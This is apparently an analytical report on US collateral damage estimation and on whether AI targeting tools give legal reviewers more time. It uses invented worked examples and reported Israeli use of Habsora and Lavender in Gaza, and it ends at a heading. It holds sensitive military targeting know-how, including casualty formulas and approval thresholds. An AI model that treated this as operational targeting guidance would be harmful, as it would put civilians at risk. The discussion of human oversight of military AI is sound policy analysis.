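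| 5 | The same weapon, plus the number of people nearby | Compare the casualty estimate with a limit |

The Joint Chiefs call Level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst checks that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and stops if either condition is not met. They then search the area for civilian buildings, human shields and dangerous materials. If the latest usable imagery is at least 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. A building with both military and civilian uses always goes to Level 5, where everyone inside counts as a civilian unless there is intelligence to the contrary.

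An attack with a low estimate can still put people at risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside the radius and each had a 9 percent chance, the attack would seriously wound 1.8 of them on average, but the file would contain no casualty figure. The actual risk at that distance will usually be lower, because the tables round distances up and include the allowance for a miss.

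At Level 5 the analyst estimates casualties separately for day, night and special occasions such as religious holidays. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared each figure with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which the Secretary of Defense, the President or a regional commander set for the operation. If at least one figure was at or below the cutoff, the estimate counted as low and the attack was restricted to that time. If every figure was above it, the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that power. The cutoff determined who had to approve a strike, but a strike that met it could still be unlawful, since five expected deaths can be excessive when the target has little value.

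The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported, so the example below follows the older procedure.

### A school beside the warehouse

Suppose a two-storey school with no yard stands 100 feet (30 metres) from the rocket warehouse. Every distance, population figure and limit in this example is invented. The published instruction has only a blank population table, and the military keeps the radius tables on a classified network.

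At Level 1 the radius is 3,000 feet, which includes the school and much of the town. At Level 2 it is 1,500 feet. At Level 3 the planners choose a large bomb with a delayed fuze, which cuts the radius to 300 feet. At Level 4 the analyst identifies the school as a brick building and finds a radius of 130 feet. Part of the school is still within that radius, so the case goes to Level 5.

The school is 100 feet long and 60 feet deep. With two floors it has 12,000 square feet, and half of that lies within the radius. The population table gives 20 people per 1,000 square feet for a school by day and 0.5 by night. The last input is a casualty factor, which for an indoor space can take only two values. It is 1 if any part of the building falls in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. The inner half ends at 65 feet, so the school gets 0.25. The formula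 is:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

By day that gives 6 × 20 × 0.25, or 30 casualties. By night it gives 6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.75, which the analyst rounds up to 1. If the cutoff is 5, the night estimate is low and the commander may attack only at night.

Now suppose families who fled fighting elsewhere are sleeping in the classrooms, 15 people per 1,000 square feet. The night figure becomes 22.5, rounded up to 23. Both figures are now above the cutoff, so the decision goes to Washington.

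| Case | Day | Night | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, population from the table | 30 | 1 | Low, night attack only |
| Large bomb, families sleeping in the school | 30 | 23 | High, senior approval needed |
| Smaller bomb with a 90-foot radius | No count needed | No count needed | Low at Level 4, any time |

The smaller bomb does not reach the school. If it can destroy enough of the rockets, using it protects the families inside even when the analyst does not know they are there.

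The estimate can also jump when the danger barely changes. If the school stood 66 feet from the warehouse, the whole building would be in the outer half of the radius, and the daytime estimate would be 60. At 64 feet, one edge of the building would be in the inner half, and the estimate would be 240. An error of two feet in plotting the wall could therefore quadruple the estimate.

### What software can do

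American forces used software for these estimates long before the current AI tools. An earlier edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), authorised two automated programs. The Joint Targeting School now introduces students to a newer one, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation software.

Several steps in the school example are easy to automate. A program can draw the area around the warehouse, search a database for protected sites inside it, look up the population figure, multiply, and produce the picture that goes to the commander. Because the Joint Chiefs designed the method to work with or without such a program, one that uses the same tables should give the same answer faster.

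Arithmetic seems to be a small part of making an estimate. In the practical part of the school's examination, students have 105 minutes if they use a calculator and 90 minutes if they use an electronic format or worksheet, a difference of one-seventh. This is an allowance for students, not a measured saving, and a program that also draws the areas and searches the database could save more time.

Much of the remaining work is deciding what the buildings are. An analyst has to judge whether a shed is habitable and whether a wall is brick or something weaker, which the Joint Chiefs describe as slow work that needs a lot of intelligence. As a shortcut, the instruction lets the analyst base a single radius on the nearest or the weakest building. Assessing every building near the target separately takes longer but tends to give a more refined casualty estimate. If software frees an hour of an analyst's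 time, spending that hour on separate assessments would make the estimate better as well as faster. Within this method, that is the most direct way for automation to allow closer review.

Automated searches for protected sites depend on a complete and accurate no-strike list. The list includes hospitals, schools, religious buildings and refugee camps, and the Joint Chiefs warn that automated tools need accurate positions for them. The Joint Chiefs also rank cities by size for building the list, from the national capital down to places with fewer than 20,000 people, so a school in a small town is more likely to be missing than one in the capital. Analysts are supposed to check imagery for unlisted sites, but they may skip that check if they trust a search that found no protected sites.

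Some developers have tried to detect protected people and objects directly in imagery. Athena AI, an Australian system that was the subject of a 2022 case study, is an early example. Such a tool could catch a clinic that nobody had entered in the database. It might also spot people walking along the road, whom the American method leaves out unless staff can predict their presence. A warning from the tool is a reason for a reviewer to stop and look, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that a building is empty, because an overhead camera cannot see people inside.

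Software could also replace the population table with a live count. The IDF reportedly did something like this in Gaza with drone footage and phone signals. A live count might have found the families in the school, which a table of typical school attendance could not do. But counting phones introduces other errors, because small children rarely carry them and a family may share one. If the program finds 20 phones in the school and assumes two people per phone, it counts 40 people, but there would be 100 if the true ratio were five per phone.

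### What the legal adviser gains

A legal adviser who reads many files benefits when they share a format. Under the American method, each file states the level reached, the weapon and fuze, any limit on timing and, at Level 5, the casualty figures. Analysts must also record the assumptions behind their choice of technique, using the electronic target folder, and mention them when they brief the commander. A lawyer who knows where to find the population figure can quickly see whether it came from a table or from someone watching the building.

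Software also makes it faster to assess alternatives. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon and timing, so a lawyer reviewing the school case should want to know what the smaller bomb would do. Suppose an analyst needs forty minutes to work out each alternative by hand. Three would take two hours, and a lawyer in a busy headquarters may decide not to ask for them. If the software needs five minutes for each, all three take fifteen minutes. The lawyer gains no free time but can request comparisons that used to take too long.

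The gain could be larger for fleeting targets. The shortened field estimate for those strikes is typically spoken, and the Joint Chiefs call it a "degraded mode". In the field, they do not normally allow Level 4 analysis, the more refined calculation that might clear a weapon for use near buildings. A program fast enough to run the formal method within the truck's twenty minutes would give the reviewer a written estimate instead of a spoken one.

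For a moving vehicle, the instruction also permits analysts to draw the radius around the buildings along its likely route instead of around the vehicle. The resulting map shows where on the road a strike would be too close to civilians. Software could draw this map before the vehicle reaches the first building, and the commander could wait for an open stretch of road.

### What the estimate leaves out

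The method assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Someone else has to establish, for example, that a warehouse holds rockets, and the analyst only confirms that they have done so. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, which cites feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If that is still true, faster estimates do not address the most common cause of collateral damage.

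Misidentification also makes the casualty figure wrong. The calculation covers the school but leaves out anyone inside the warehouse, because the file describes the warehouse as purely military. If the warehouse really belongs to a bakery and thirty people work there, the estimate for a night attack is still 1, and more careful work on the school would not reveal the mistake.

The Joint Chiefs also exclude some physical dangers from the estimate, including weapon malfunctions and harm to people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as passing drivers. They exclude secondary explosions because nobody can predict these consistently. This is a serious gap when the target is a warehouse full of rockets, since the rockets could do more damage to the school than the bomb. The instruction leaves commanders to keep the extra risk in mind, so the reviewer has to raise it even though the estimate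 doesn't include it.

Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs call them "perishable", and an estimate that relies on pattern of life is valid only while staff keep observing. Software helps because it can quickly repeat the calculation just before the attack. But if nobody has observed a nearby school for a month, the new calculation will use month-old information about it and give the same result.

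The estimate covers only part of the harm that counts under the proportionality rule. The formula does not separate deaths from injuries, and it leaves out damage to the school building, although the rule also counts damage to civilian objects. A night attack with an estimate of one casualty could still leave the town without a school. The estimate also leaves out military advantage, so the casualty figure would be the same whether the rockets were about to hit a city or were too old to fire.

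### Whether the number displaces the judgement

Militaries present the estimate as advice. The Joint Chiefs tell staff never to portray it as a precise casualty count, and they do not want commanders to hold fire on a lawful target solely because of it. The French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly introduced its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

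Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision-support systems may reduce the assessment of proportionality to a numerical computation and sideline legal and ethical judgement. In Dorsey's account, militaries were already turning complex judgements into statistical models and thresholds, such as the casualty cutoff, and the speed and scale of AI make this habit more dangerous. Dorsey accepts that the tools can sometimes help protect civilians, but expects reliance on them to weaken a commander's own reasoning.

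The school file shows how this could happen. The lawyer receives it with an estimate of 1, a limit of 5 and the word "low". The lawyer can still ask whether destroying the rockets is worth a civilian's life, or whether the smaller bomb would reduce the expected harm to zero. But the file looks complete, and it gives a number only for expected harm, not for military advantage. This makes it easy to compare the harm with the limit, which is a matter of policy, instead of with the advantage, as the law requires.

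Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, is concerned that the layout of options can influence which one a person picks. If the first screen offers a large bomb at night, marked as low expected collateral damage, and a smaller bomb appears two screens later, many users may never reach the second option. Woodcock also worries that militaries use these systems to remove friction from human judgement. An analyst who takes forty minutes to produce an estimate has time to consider, for example, the risk to a nearby school.

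Both arguments depend on how people respond to machine output, which has to be tested by experiment. They do not show that a reviewer would judge better without a number. An officer who says that a strike will hurt "a few people at most" is also making an estimate, and nobody can check how the officer arrived at it.

The main defence of a common method is that other people can check its estimates. A second analyst can repeat the school calculation and get the same answer, or can object that 0.5 people per 1,000 square feet is wrong this month because of the displaced families. They then disagree about only one input, and someone can send a drone to check it. Staff can also compare estimates with results over many strikes. If 200 strikes each had an estimate of 1 and investigators found 600 casualties, the estimates would clearly be too low. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibration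 could correct such systematic underestimates, as well as overestimates that hold back attacks for no good reason. The Pentagon says that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes.

Checking estimates against actual casualties requires investigators who count the casualties properly. If the military misses most of the deaths, its estimates will seem accurate when they are too low. Checking can also improve only the forecast of harm, not the weighing of that harm against the military advantage.

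Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, has defended the casualty cutoff. She told Defense Daily that such values were critical because they forced a conversation about which civilian casualties were acceptable. Dorsey fears that the number will replace that conversation. The school example suggests that each can be right about different strikes. Senior officials have to discuss the strike if the estimate is 23, but not if it is 1 because nobody has noticed the sleeping families. A cutoff moves attention toward cases with high estimates, which helps only if the low estimates are reliable. A headquarters could guard against mistaken low estimates by having a second analyst recheck the inputs for a random sample of them, using some of the time that the software saves.

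Collateral damage estimates will become harder to check if a machine-learning model supplies the number of people in a building. Students at the Joint Targeting School learn to do the calculation by hand, and the lesson on automation comes after their examinations, so an analyst trained this way can redo an estimate that looks wrong. With a model's count, the analyst can still repeat the multiplication, but can check the count itself only by finding out independently how many people are in the building.

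## Where the saved hours can go

Software that assembles target files and estimates civilian harm frees staff hours at a headquarters. The headquarters can then review each target more closely, process more targets, work with fewer staff, or decide on the same number of targets sooner. The claim is true only if the hours go to closer review, though a commander may have good reasons to choose any of the other uses.

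Officials have presented all three alternatives, more targets, smaller staffs and faster operations, as gains. A European general told The Economist, in *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, that "we are moving from ten targets a day to 300", with 3,000 as the aspiration. The comparison of 20 soldiers with 2,000 at the 18th Airborne Corps is about smaller staffs. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, in The Straits Times, quotes its aim that AI should "increase the tempo of operations".

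The effect of each choice on review follows from a simple relation:

review time per target = reviewer hours ÷ number of targets

Reviewer hours include only the time people spend reviewing, which is less than their time on duty. Army lawyers also advise on the rules of engagement and many other matters, as FAS notes in *Army Lawyers Face “Legal Intensity of Military Operations”*. Software that saves an analyst an hour does not give a lawyer an extra hour for review.

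### Ten analysts and two lawyers

A hypothetical headquarters has ten analysts and two lawyers, who each work ten hours a day, only on targeting. Each target needs ten analyst-hours, so the analysts' 100 hours a day are enough for ten targets. The lawyers' 20 hours allow two hours of legal review per target.

Then a fusion tool cuts the analysts' work from ten hours per target to two.

| Use of the saved time | Targets a day | Analysts | Analyst-hours per target | Lawyer time per target |
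|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 hours |
| Closer review | 10 | 10 | 2, plus 8 for verification | 2 hours |
| More targets | 50 | 10 | 2 | 24 minutes |
| Fewer staff | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 hours |
| Faster decision | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 hours or less |

If the headquarters stays at ten targets, it has 80 analyst-hours a day for verification. An analyst could spend eight more hours on the rocket warehouse, looking for an independent source or searching old footage for people who arrive at night. That would be closer review by analysts but not by lawyers, who would have the same amount of time as before. The analysts' hours may well be the more useful ones if misidentified targets still cause most collateral damage incidents, as the Joint Chiefs reported in 2015 that they did.

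If the headquarters increases to fifty targets a day, legal review falls from two hours per target to 24 minutes. Restoring the two-hour review would take 100 lawyer-hours a day, or ten lawyers instead of two, even though the number of analysts has not changed.

Faster decisions also put a less obvious pressure on the lawyers. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours preparing a target's file and a lawyer then spends two reviewing it. If AI cuts the preparation to two hours, legal review goes from a sixth of the total time to half, even though it takes no longer than before. A commander who wants to save another hour will probably try to take it from the legal review.

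A headquarters can also mix these uses. At twenty targets a day, the analysts spend 40 hours on routine work and have 60 left, so each target gets three hours of extra verification and one hour from a lawyer. That is more checking by analysts than before, but less by lawyers. The two kinds of hours are not interchangeable, because an analyst can find out whether a warehouse holds rockets but does not have a lawyer's training for advising on whether the expected harm would be excessive. Total review time per target can therefore rise while legal review shrinks. Here the total rises from two hours to four, and the headquarters could go up to thirty targets a day before it fell back to two, with even less of a lawyer's time for each target.

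### A tool for the lawyers

Suppose now that routine work takes 1.5 of the lawyer's two hours, leaving half an hour for judgement. The analysts' tool then becomes a problem well before fifty targets a day, because at just over thirteen the lawyers have time only for the routine work.

A second tool, built for the lawyers, cuts their routine work from 1.5 hours to 0.5. For N targets a day, each target then gets:

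judgement time = 20/N − 0.5 hours

| Targets a day | Lawyer time per target | Judgement time without the lawyers' tool | Judgement time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 20 | 60 minutes | None | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 40 minutes | None | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 30 minutes | None | None |
| 50 | 24 minutes | None | None |

At ten targets, the lawyers' tool triples the judgement time per target, which is the strongest result for the claim in this example. Doubling the number of targets to twenty cancels the gain. At forty there is no judgement time left, and at fifty the lawyers have six minutes too little per file to finish even the routine work.

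Total hours can hide this. At twenty targets a day, the two lawyers together spend ten hours weighing cases, up from five before either tool arrived. The headquarters could truthfully announce that its lawyers spend twice as long on judgement, even though each target still gets half an hour.

The US Air Force has paid for early work on a tool of this kind, which was only a proof of concept in 2022. In an interview that year for Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence*, Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, said that lawyers have to absorb a large amount of information about each target, sometimes very quickly. He wanted the tool to let them focus on selected parts of it. Alex Heit, a vice president of VISIMO, the company developing the tool, said that it should make reviews more effective and "decrease the amount of time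 for decision making". If the commander uses a saved hour to decide sooner, the lawyer cannot spend that hour on the file, so these aims compete unless somebody divides the saved time between them.

### When proposals outrun review

If the analysts send the lawyers fifty files a day and the lawyers can review only ten at two hours each, the headquarters has to let files wait, shorten the reviews, approve some targets by category, or find more reviewers.

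Letting files wait preserves the review time for each target the lawyers examine. It also lets the commander send them the ten most valuable targets first. But the backlog grows by forty files a day, reaching 280 after a week. The information in the files goes out of date, so an analyst has to recheck an old file before anyone can rely on it. Commanders can also see the backlog and may blame the lawyers for it.

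Shorter reviews are harder to notice because every file still gets a signature. Reviewers in a hurry also have to leave something out, and the slowest checks are the obvious candidates. Dorsey and Moffett, in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), argue that states already put the proportionality assessment first and accept some civilian harm, instead of taking the time-consuming precautions that the law requires before it. They assert this without measuring it. It would fit the incentives, though, because software can estimate casualties in seconds but cannot shorten a week of watching a building.

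Other fields where people must approve AI output face the same overload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models what happens when submissions grow faster than the capacity to review them. In the model, combining a limit on submissions with a scoring scheme postpones overload by a median of three years, compared with strengthening supervision alone. The advantage disappears if the effect of the scoring fades within about six years. These numbers depend on assumed parameters, not data from any real organisation, military or otherwise. The reasoning carries over more easily. Extra reviewers add a fixed amount of capacity, which growing submissions eventually use up, whereas a limit acts on the growth itself. With a limit, someone must also decide openly which files go unread. In the invented headquarters, a rule that the lawyers accept ten files a day would be such a limit.

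Approval by category means lawyers set conditions in advance instead of reading each file that meets them. They might clear strikes on rocket launchers in open country with no building within 500 metres. If 35 of the fifty files met the conditions, the lawyers could give the other fifteen 80 minutes each. The average across all fifty would still be 24 minutes, but more of the time would go to strikes near civilians. Someone has to sort the files, though, and if that person mistakes a water truck for a launcher, no lawyer sees the error.

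Some military lawyers want to go further in this direction. An article distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service, proposes that Army lawyers move from directly advising on operations to preparing leaders to act within legal limits on their own. The article justifies the change as an aid to survival because it would eliminate a radio transmission, but a lawyer at the command post would also no longer review a target between its detection and the strike.

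Hiring more reviewers is the only one of the four responses that keeps both fifty targets and two hours of legal review, but it is slow. A headquarters can install software faster than it can train eight lawyers, so even if it intends to hire them, it is likely to have backlogs or shorter reviews for a time.

### Who sets the deadline

Someone may be to blame for a shortage of review time, depending on its cause. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of scarcity. Time is inherently scarce when the situation itself allows little of it, and the scarcity is induced when superiors press people to decide at the machine's pace.

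Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes. Advocates of AI for early warning make a claim similar to the one about closer legal review, that faster analysis of sensor data should give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A detector with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong in a particular case, it can make mistakes that no person would make, and its outputs often cannot be explained. Someone therefore has to check the alarm, which may take as long as the software saved. Suppose people need ten of the 25 minutes available to read the sensors, leaving leaders fifteen. If software needs one minute but its alarm takes twelve to check, leaders have only twelve. These figures are invented, and the argument does not establish how long real checks take. The problem is also less worrying when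 the target is a truck with a rocket launcher, because a second look at the video might be enough to confirm the identification in seconds.

Their example of induced scarcity comes from press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, which describe a machine producing targets faster than people could review them and superiors pushing the reviewers to keep up. The invented headquarters faces the same problem with fifty targets. If the rockets will stay in the warehouse all week, the lawyer has to finish in 24 minutes only because of the number of other files the commander wants done today.

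The two kinds of scarcity need different remedies. Faster software can help the crew watching the truck, but it does little for reviewers whose commander raises the quota each time they catch up. Those reviewers need a lower quota or more colleagues.

It is not always easy to tell urgency that comes from the situation from haste that an army chooses. A commander may say that the rockets in the warehouse will hit a city tomorrow, but the situation is only that urgent if the commander is right. Competition between armies makes the distinction harder. In 2021 General Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, recalled that a lawyer at the map board "always got a say" in decisions in Afghanistan and that the discussion usually took some time. In a future war of missiles and robot swarms, he told Breaking Defense, commanders would not have even 30 seconds for it. If both sides speed up because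 they expect the other to, each can say that the enemy forced it to hurry.

### Why a headquarters may choose volume

Targets are easier to count than scrutiny. The White House reported that American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, including 2,000 command-and-control centres and 1,450 industrial bases, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. A government can publish such a list as a sign of progress. It would struggle to do the same with hours of review, and it has no visible result to report when a lawyer stops a strike.

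Individual reviewers can also be judged by their output. Amoroso and colleagues quote an anonymous source in the Israeli targeting division, who told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." If this one person's account is accurate, an analyst who used a saved hour to recheck a file would look less productive than a colleague who used it to start another.

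Commanders can also want to strike more targets for reasons other than appearances. A launcher left intact today may be used to kill people tonight, and destroying an enemy's launchers in a week instead of a month may end the danger sooner. A commander has to weigh the harm from late strikes against the harm from strikes that weren't checked properly, and a count of targets measures neither.

Several things can still limit the number of targets. For example, a force may have only enough aircraft or bombs for fifteen strikes a day. With both tools, the two lawyers could then give each target 80 minutes, 50 of them for judgement, but only if the commander chooses the fifteen before legal review starts. If all fifty files go to the lawyers first, each gets 24 minutes, and the lawyers spend most of their day on targets that nobody attacks. The number of targets in the formula is therefore the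 number that lawyers review, which can be much higher than the number that the force strikes.

The supply of weapons is also becoming less of a limit on how many targets a force can strike. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that an army can build more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. He writes that Ukraine can afford to produce four million drones a year. These drones could not replace a large bomb against a warehouse, but they would let a force strike many more vehicles and small groups of people. These are often the fleeting targets that get the least review.

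Reviewers should eventually gain time as worthwhile targets run out. If the enemy has 200 military sites, the invented headquarters gets through them in twenty days at ten a day, or in four days at fifty. Its staff then have time to spare, unless it lowers its standard for what is worth attacking. Dorsey and Moffett expect the standard to fall. They argue that software that flags unusual movements and associations enlarges the set of people and objects a military regards as targets, and that the result is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets."

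Policy is the remaining limit, and the law leaves plenty of room for it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything. Software that generates targets removes this last restraint but not the others. With the legal scholar Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky has considered stricter rules for strikes that use such software, for example permitting them only against high-value targets. Such a rule would indirectly lengthen the review of each file by reducing the number of files. Shereshevsky admits that defining a high-value target would be hard and that the defending side might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

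### The rebound effect

In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had raised Britain's total consumption of coal, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. Economists call any loss of an expected saving through extra use a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when total use ends up higher than before. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the term "spare time rebound effect" for rebounds that come from saved time.

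Christopher Shay applied the idea to targeting before the current AI tools existed. In *The Jevons Paradox and the Economy of Drone Strikes*, Shay imagines a cruise missile that would kill one militant leader and 20 civilians, and a drone that would kill the same leader but only 10 civilians. Because each drone strike kills fewer civilians, leaders also approve strikes on lesser militants they would previously have left alone. If each of those also kills 10 civilians, the second strike brings the total to 20, the same as the missile, and the third brings it to 30. Shay concludes that approving strikes case by case is not enough, and proposes a limit on total civilian deaths in an area over a given period, with no more strikes allowed once commanders reach it.

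This thought experiment depends on the leaders' appetite for extra strikes, which Shay describes as "postulated". *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: a gain in efficiency and demand that grows when the price falls. A force that wants to strike ten sites and no others meets only the first. The Israeli air force, which ran out of targets within weeks in earlier conflicts, probably met both.

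According to the same paper, for much of computing's history the limits of human attention kept demand from growing, so efficiency gains could hold total energy use roughly steady. Lawyers' time could limit targeting in the same way. If a headquarters requires two hours of legal review per target, two lawyers can review only ten targets a day, however many files the analysts finish. That limit no longer holds if the headquarters allows shorter reviews.

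Jevons's paradox concerns total coal consumption and requires a very large response to greater efficiency. In the invented headquarters, the analysts' total hours would exceed the old level only above fifty targets a day, but with both tools in use, closer legal review disappears at twenty. At that point the analysts do 40 hours of routine work instead of 20, so the extra targets have absorbed only a quarter of the 80 hours that their tool could save, yet the lawyers' judgement time is back to half an hour per target. A critic of the claim therefore needs to show only a modest rebound, not a Jevons paradox, when the number of lawyers stays the same.

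The extra use could also be more checking. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on cheap machine evaluation in general, warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law, but suggests that organisations might respond to cheaper checks by running them continuously instead of periodically, or by using several evaluators instead of one. A headquarters could, for instance, have software search the no-strike list again every hour for every file, which nobody would do by hand. But the paper also says that routine evaluation might become abundant while evaluation that needs context stays scarce. In that case, a lawyer might still spend 24 minutes on a target that had passed a hundred automated checks.

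None of these writers measures how many more targets a force pursues when each takes less work. Measuring this would require the number of targets reviewed before and after a force adopted a tool, under similar orders and against a similar enemy. Even a large increase might not be due to the tool, because armies tend to adopt such tools when they already intend to strike more. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether forces fighting in cities with deep enmity on both sides would have attacked much less without the software, or would have struck as widely as their staff could manage.

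## Israeli targeting in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had to decide how to divide its staff's time between finding targets in Gaza and checking them. Journalists have reported on Israel's campaign in Gaza more fully than on any other that used AI decision support. Nobody outside the IDF has published its targeting records, so the evidence consists of official statements, counts of strikes and interviews with current and former soldiers, most of them anonymous.

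The interviews support the first step of the claim, that the tools save time. A former officer told the Washington Post, in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished, that image-recognition software could search thousands of satellite photographs for signs of a buried rocket and do a week's work in 30 minutes. The dispute is over how the army used the time it saved.

### What the tools do

Besides Habsora, the IDF has Lavender, which it describes as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that neither tool produces intelligence an analyst could not otherwise obtain, and that an entry in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. In a written reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

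*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Sources told the magazine that Habsora, an AI system, automatically recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked over each target but did not need to spend much time on it.

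The magazine's report on Lavender followed in April 2024, and the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is a copy of it. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told the magazine that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The program had learned the habits of known militants and used them to find other people with the same habits. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people.

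Other reporting supports +972's sources on the ratings. Three people described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post, and an intelligence officer described a ranking from 0 to 100 to the Associated Press (AP). In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, also described a program that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with these accounts, unless the IDF meant only that the software does not make the final identification. The dispute about review time is separate, because a tool that scores people could be used with careful checks.

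### The checks the IDF requires

The IDF's published rules add conditions to the sequence of analyst, intelligence officer and commander described earlier. The analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion from Habsora, using its sources and any other relevant ones. Each strike also needs an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm, and the rules forbid strikes "on a category basis", without such an assessment.

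If staff follow these rules, at least three people check each target, and the software affects only where the analyst starts looking. However, the published rules do not set a minimum time or number of sources, or require a lawyer to read every file. An analyst who spent five minutes on a target and one who spent a day could both claim to have examined it independently. The IDF could therefore be right that it kept its safeguards even if each check became much shorter.

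Sources told The Washington Post that before the war, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate the target before it entered the target bank, the IDF's store of approved locations. Lavender's predictions initially needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence. The army reduced this to one at the start of the war, according to two people familiar with the system. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

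Senior commanders also could not easily single out an algorithm's recommendations for closer review. Former officials said that the reports commanders received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, although analysts could open the underlying information.

### A hundred targets a day

The most quoted figures on the number of targets come from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. +972 Magazine reports that he told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new targeting directorate, with the help of AI, generated 100 a day. The second rate is 730 times the first.

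Kochavi was counting targets created, not targets struck, but his baseline of 50 a year is still hard to reconcile with the 2014 war, when the IDF struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza. Preparing that many at 50 a year would have taken more than a century, so the baseline must leave out many targets, perhaps those that staff found during the fighting. A fairer comparison would use the number of new targets staff found per day in the 2014 war, which Kochavi did not give.

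Strike counts are a better guide to reviewers' workload, since every target struck should have passed through review. The magazine collected these counts for five operations. The last figure comes from the IDF's spokesperson, and the daily averages are each operation's count divided by its length in days.

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
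| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF first used Habsora in 2021, but it struck fewer targets a day in that year's war than in 2012. The daily rate then tripled in 2023. Faster target-finding cannot fully explain the increase, because the bombing was heaviest at the beginning, when the IDF struck 2,687 targets in five days, or 537 a day. The Washington Post reports that the early strikes drew on a bank of targets that analysts had built up over years. Habsora may have helped to fill that bank after 2021, but its main contribution during the war that began in 2023 came when the bank ran low.

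The air force had run out of targets in earlier wars, but it did not in this one. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. Because the campaign was longer, reviewers had to check many new targets during the war, at the pace of the bombing, whereas their predecessors had checked much of the target bank in peacetime.

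### Twenty people and a day

Tal Mimran, who co-wrote the article on the target room, has made the most direct comparison of review before and after these tools. In a 2025 AP investigation, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, he said that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that with AI systems the military was now approving hundreds a week.

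As a reserve legal officer, Mimran advised the head of the IDF's southern command, which is responsible for Gaza, so the account of the older process has some credibility. But the comparison uses staff and time per strike for the older process and strikes per week for the current one. AP doesn't report how many people now review a strike or how long they take.

If all 20 people spent one day on each strike, 300 strikes a week would take 6,000 person-days, or about 860 people working every day of the week. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock in the early days of the war. At 300 strikes a week, they could have spent seven person-days on each strike instead of 20.

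But the pace in the opening weeks was much higher than "hundreds a week". At 429 strikes a day, 300 people working ten hours each would have had a combined seven hours per strike for all the work, including finding the target, locating it and discarding other candidates. The older process took up to 200 hours, also assuming ten-hour days. The centre could have kept up only if nearly all of that work was routine and the software removed it, other offices did much of it, or staff did less checking. These figures are rough, since "up to 20" is a maximum and the 300 may have been only one shift.

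Mimran took an unfavourable view of the claim. He told the Washington Post that AI decision support was "a game-changer" for pace, but he did not think it was one for quality.

### Twenty seconds

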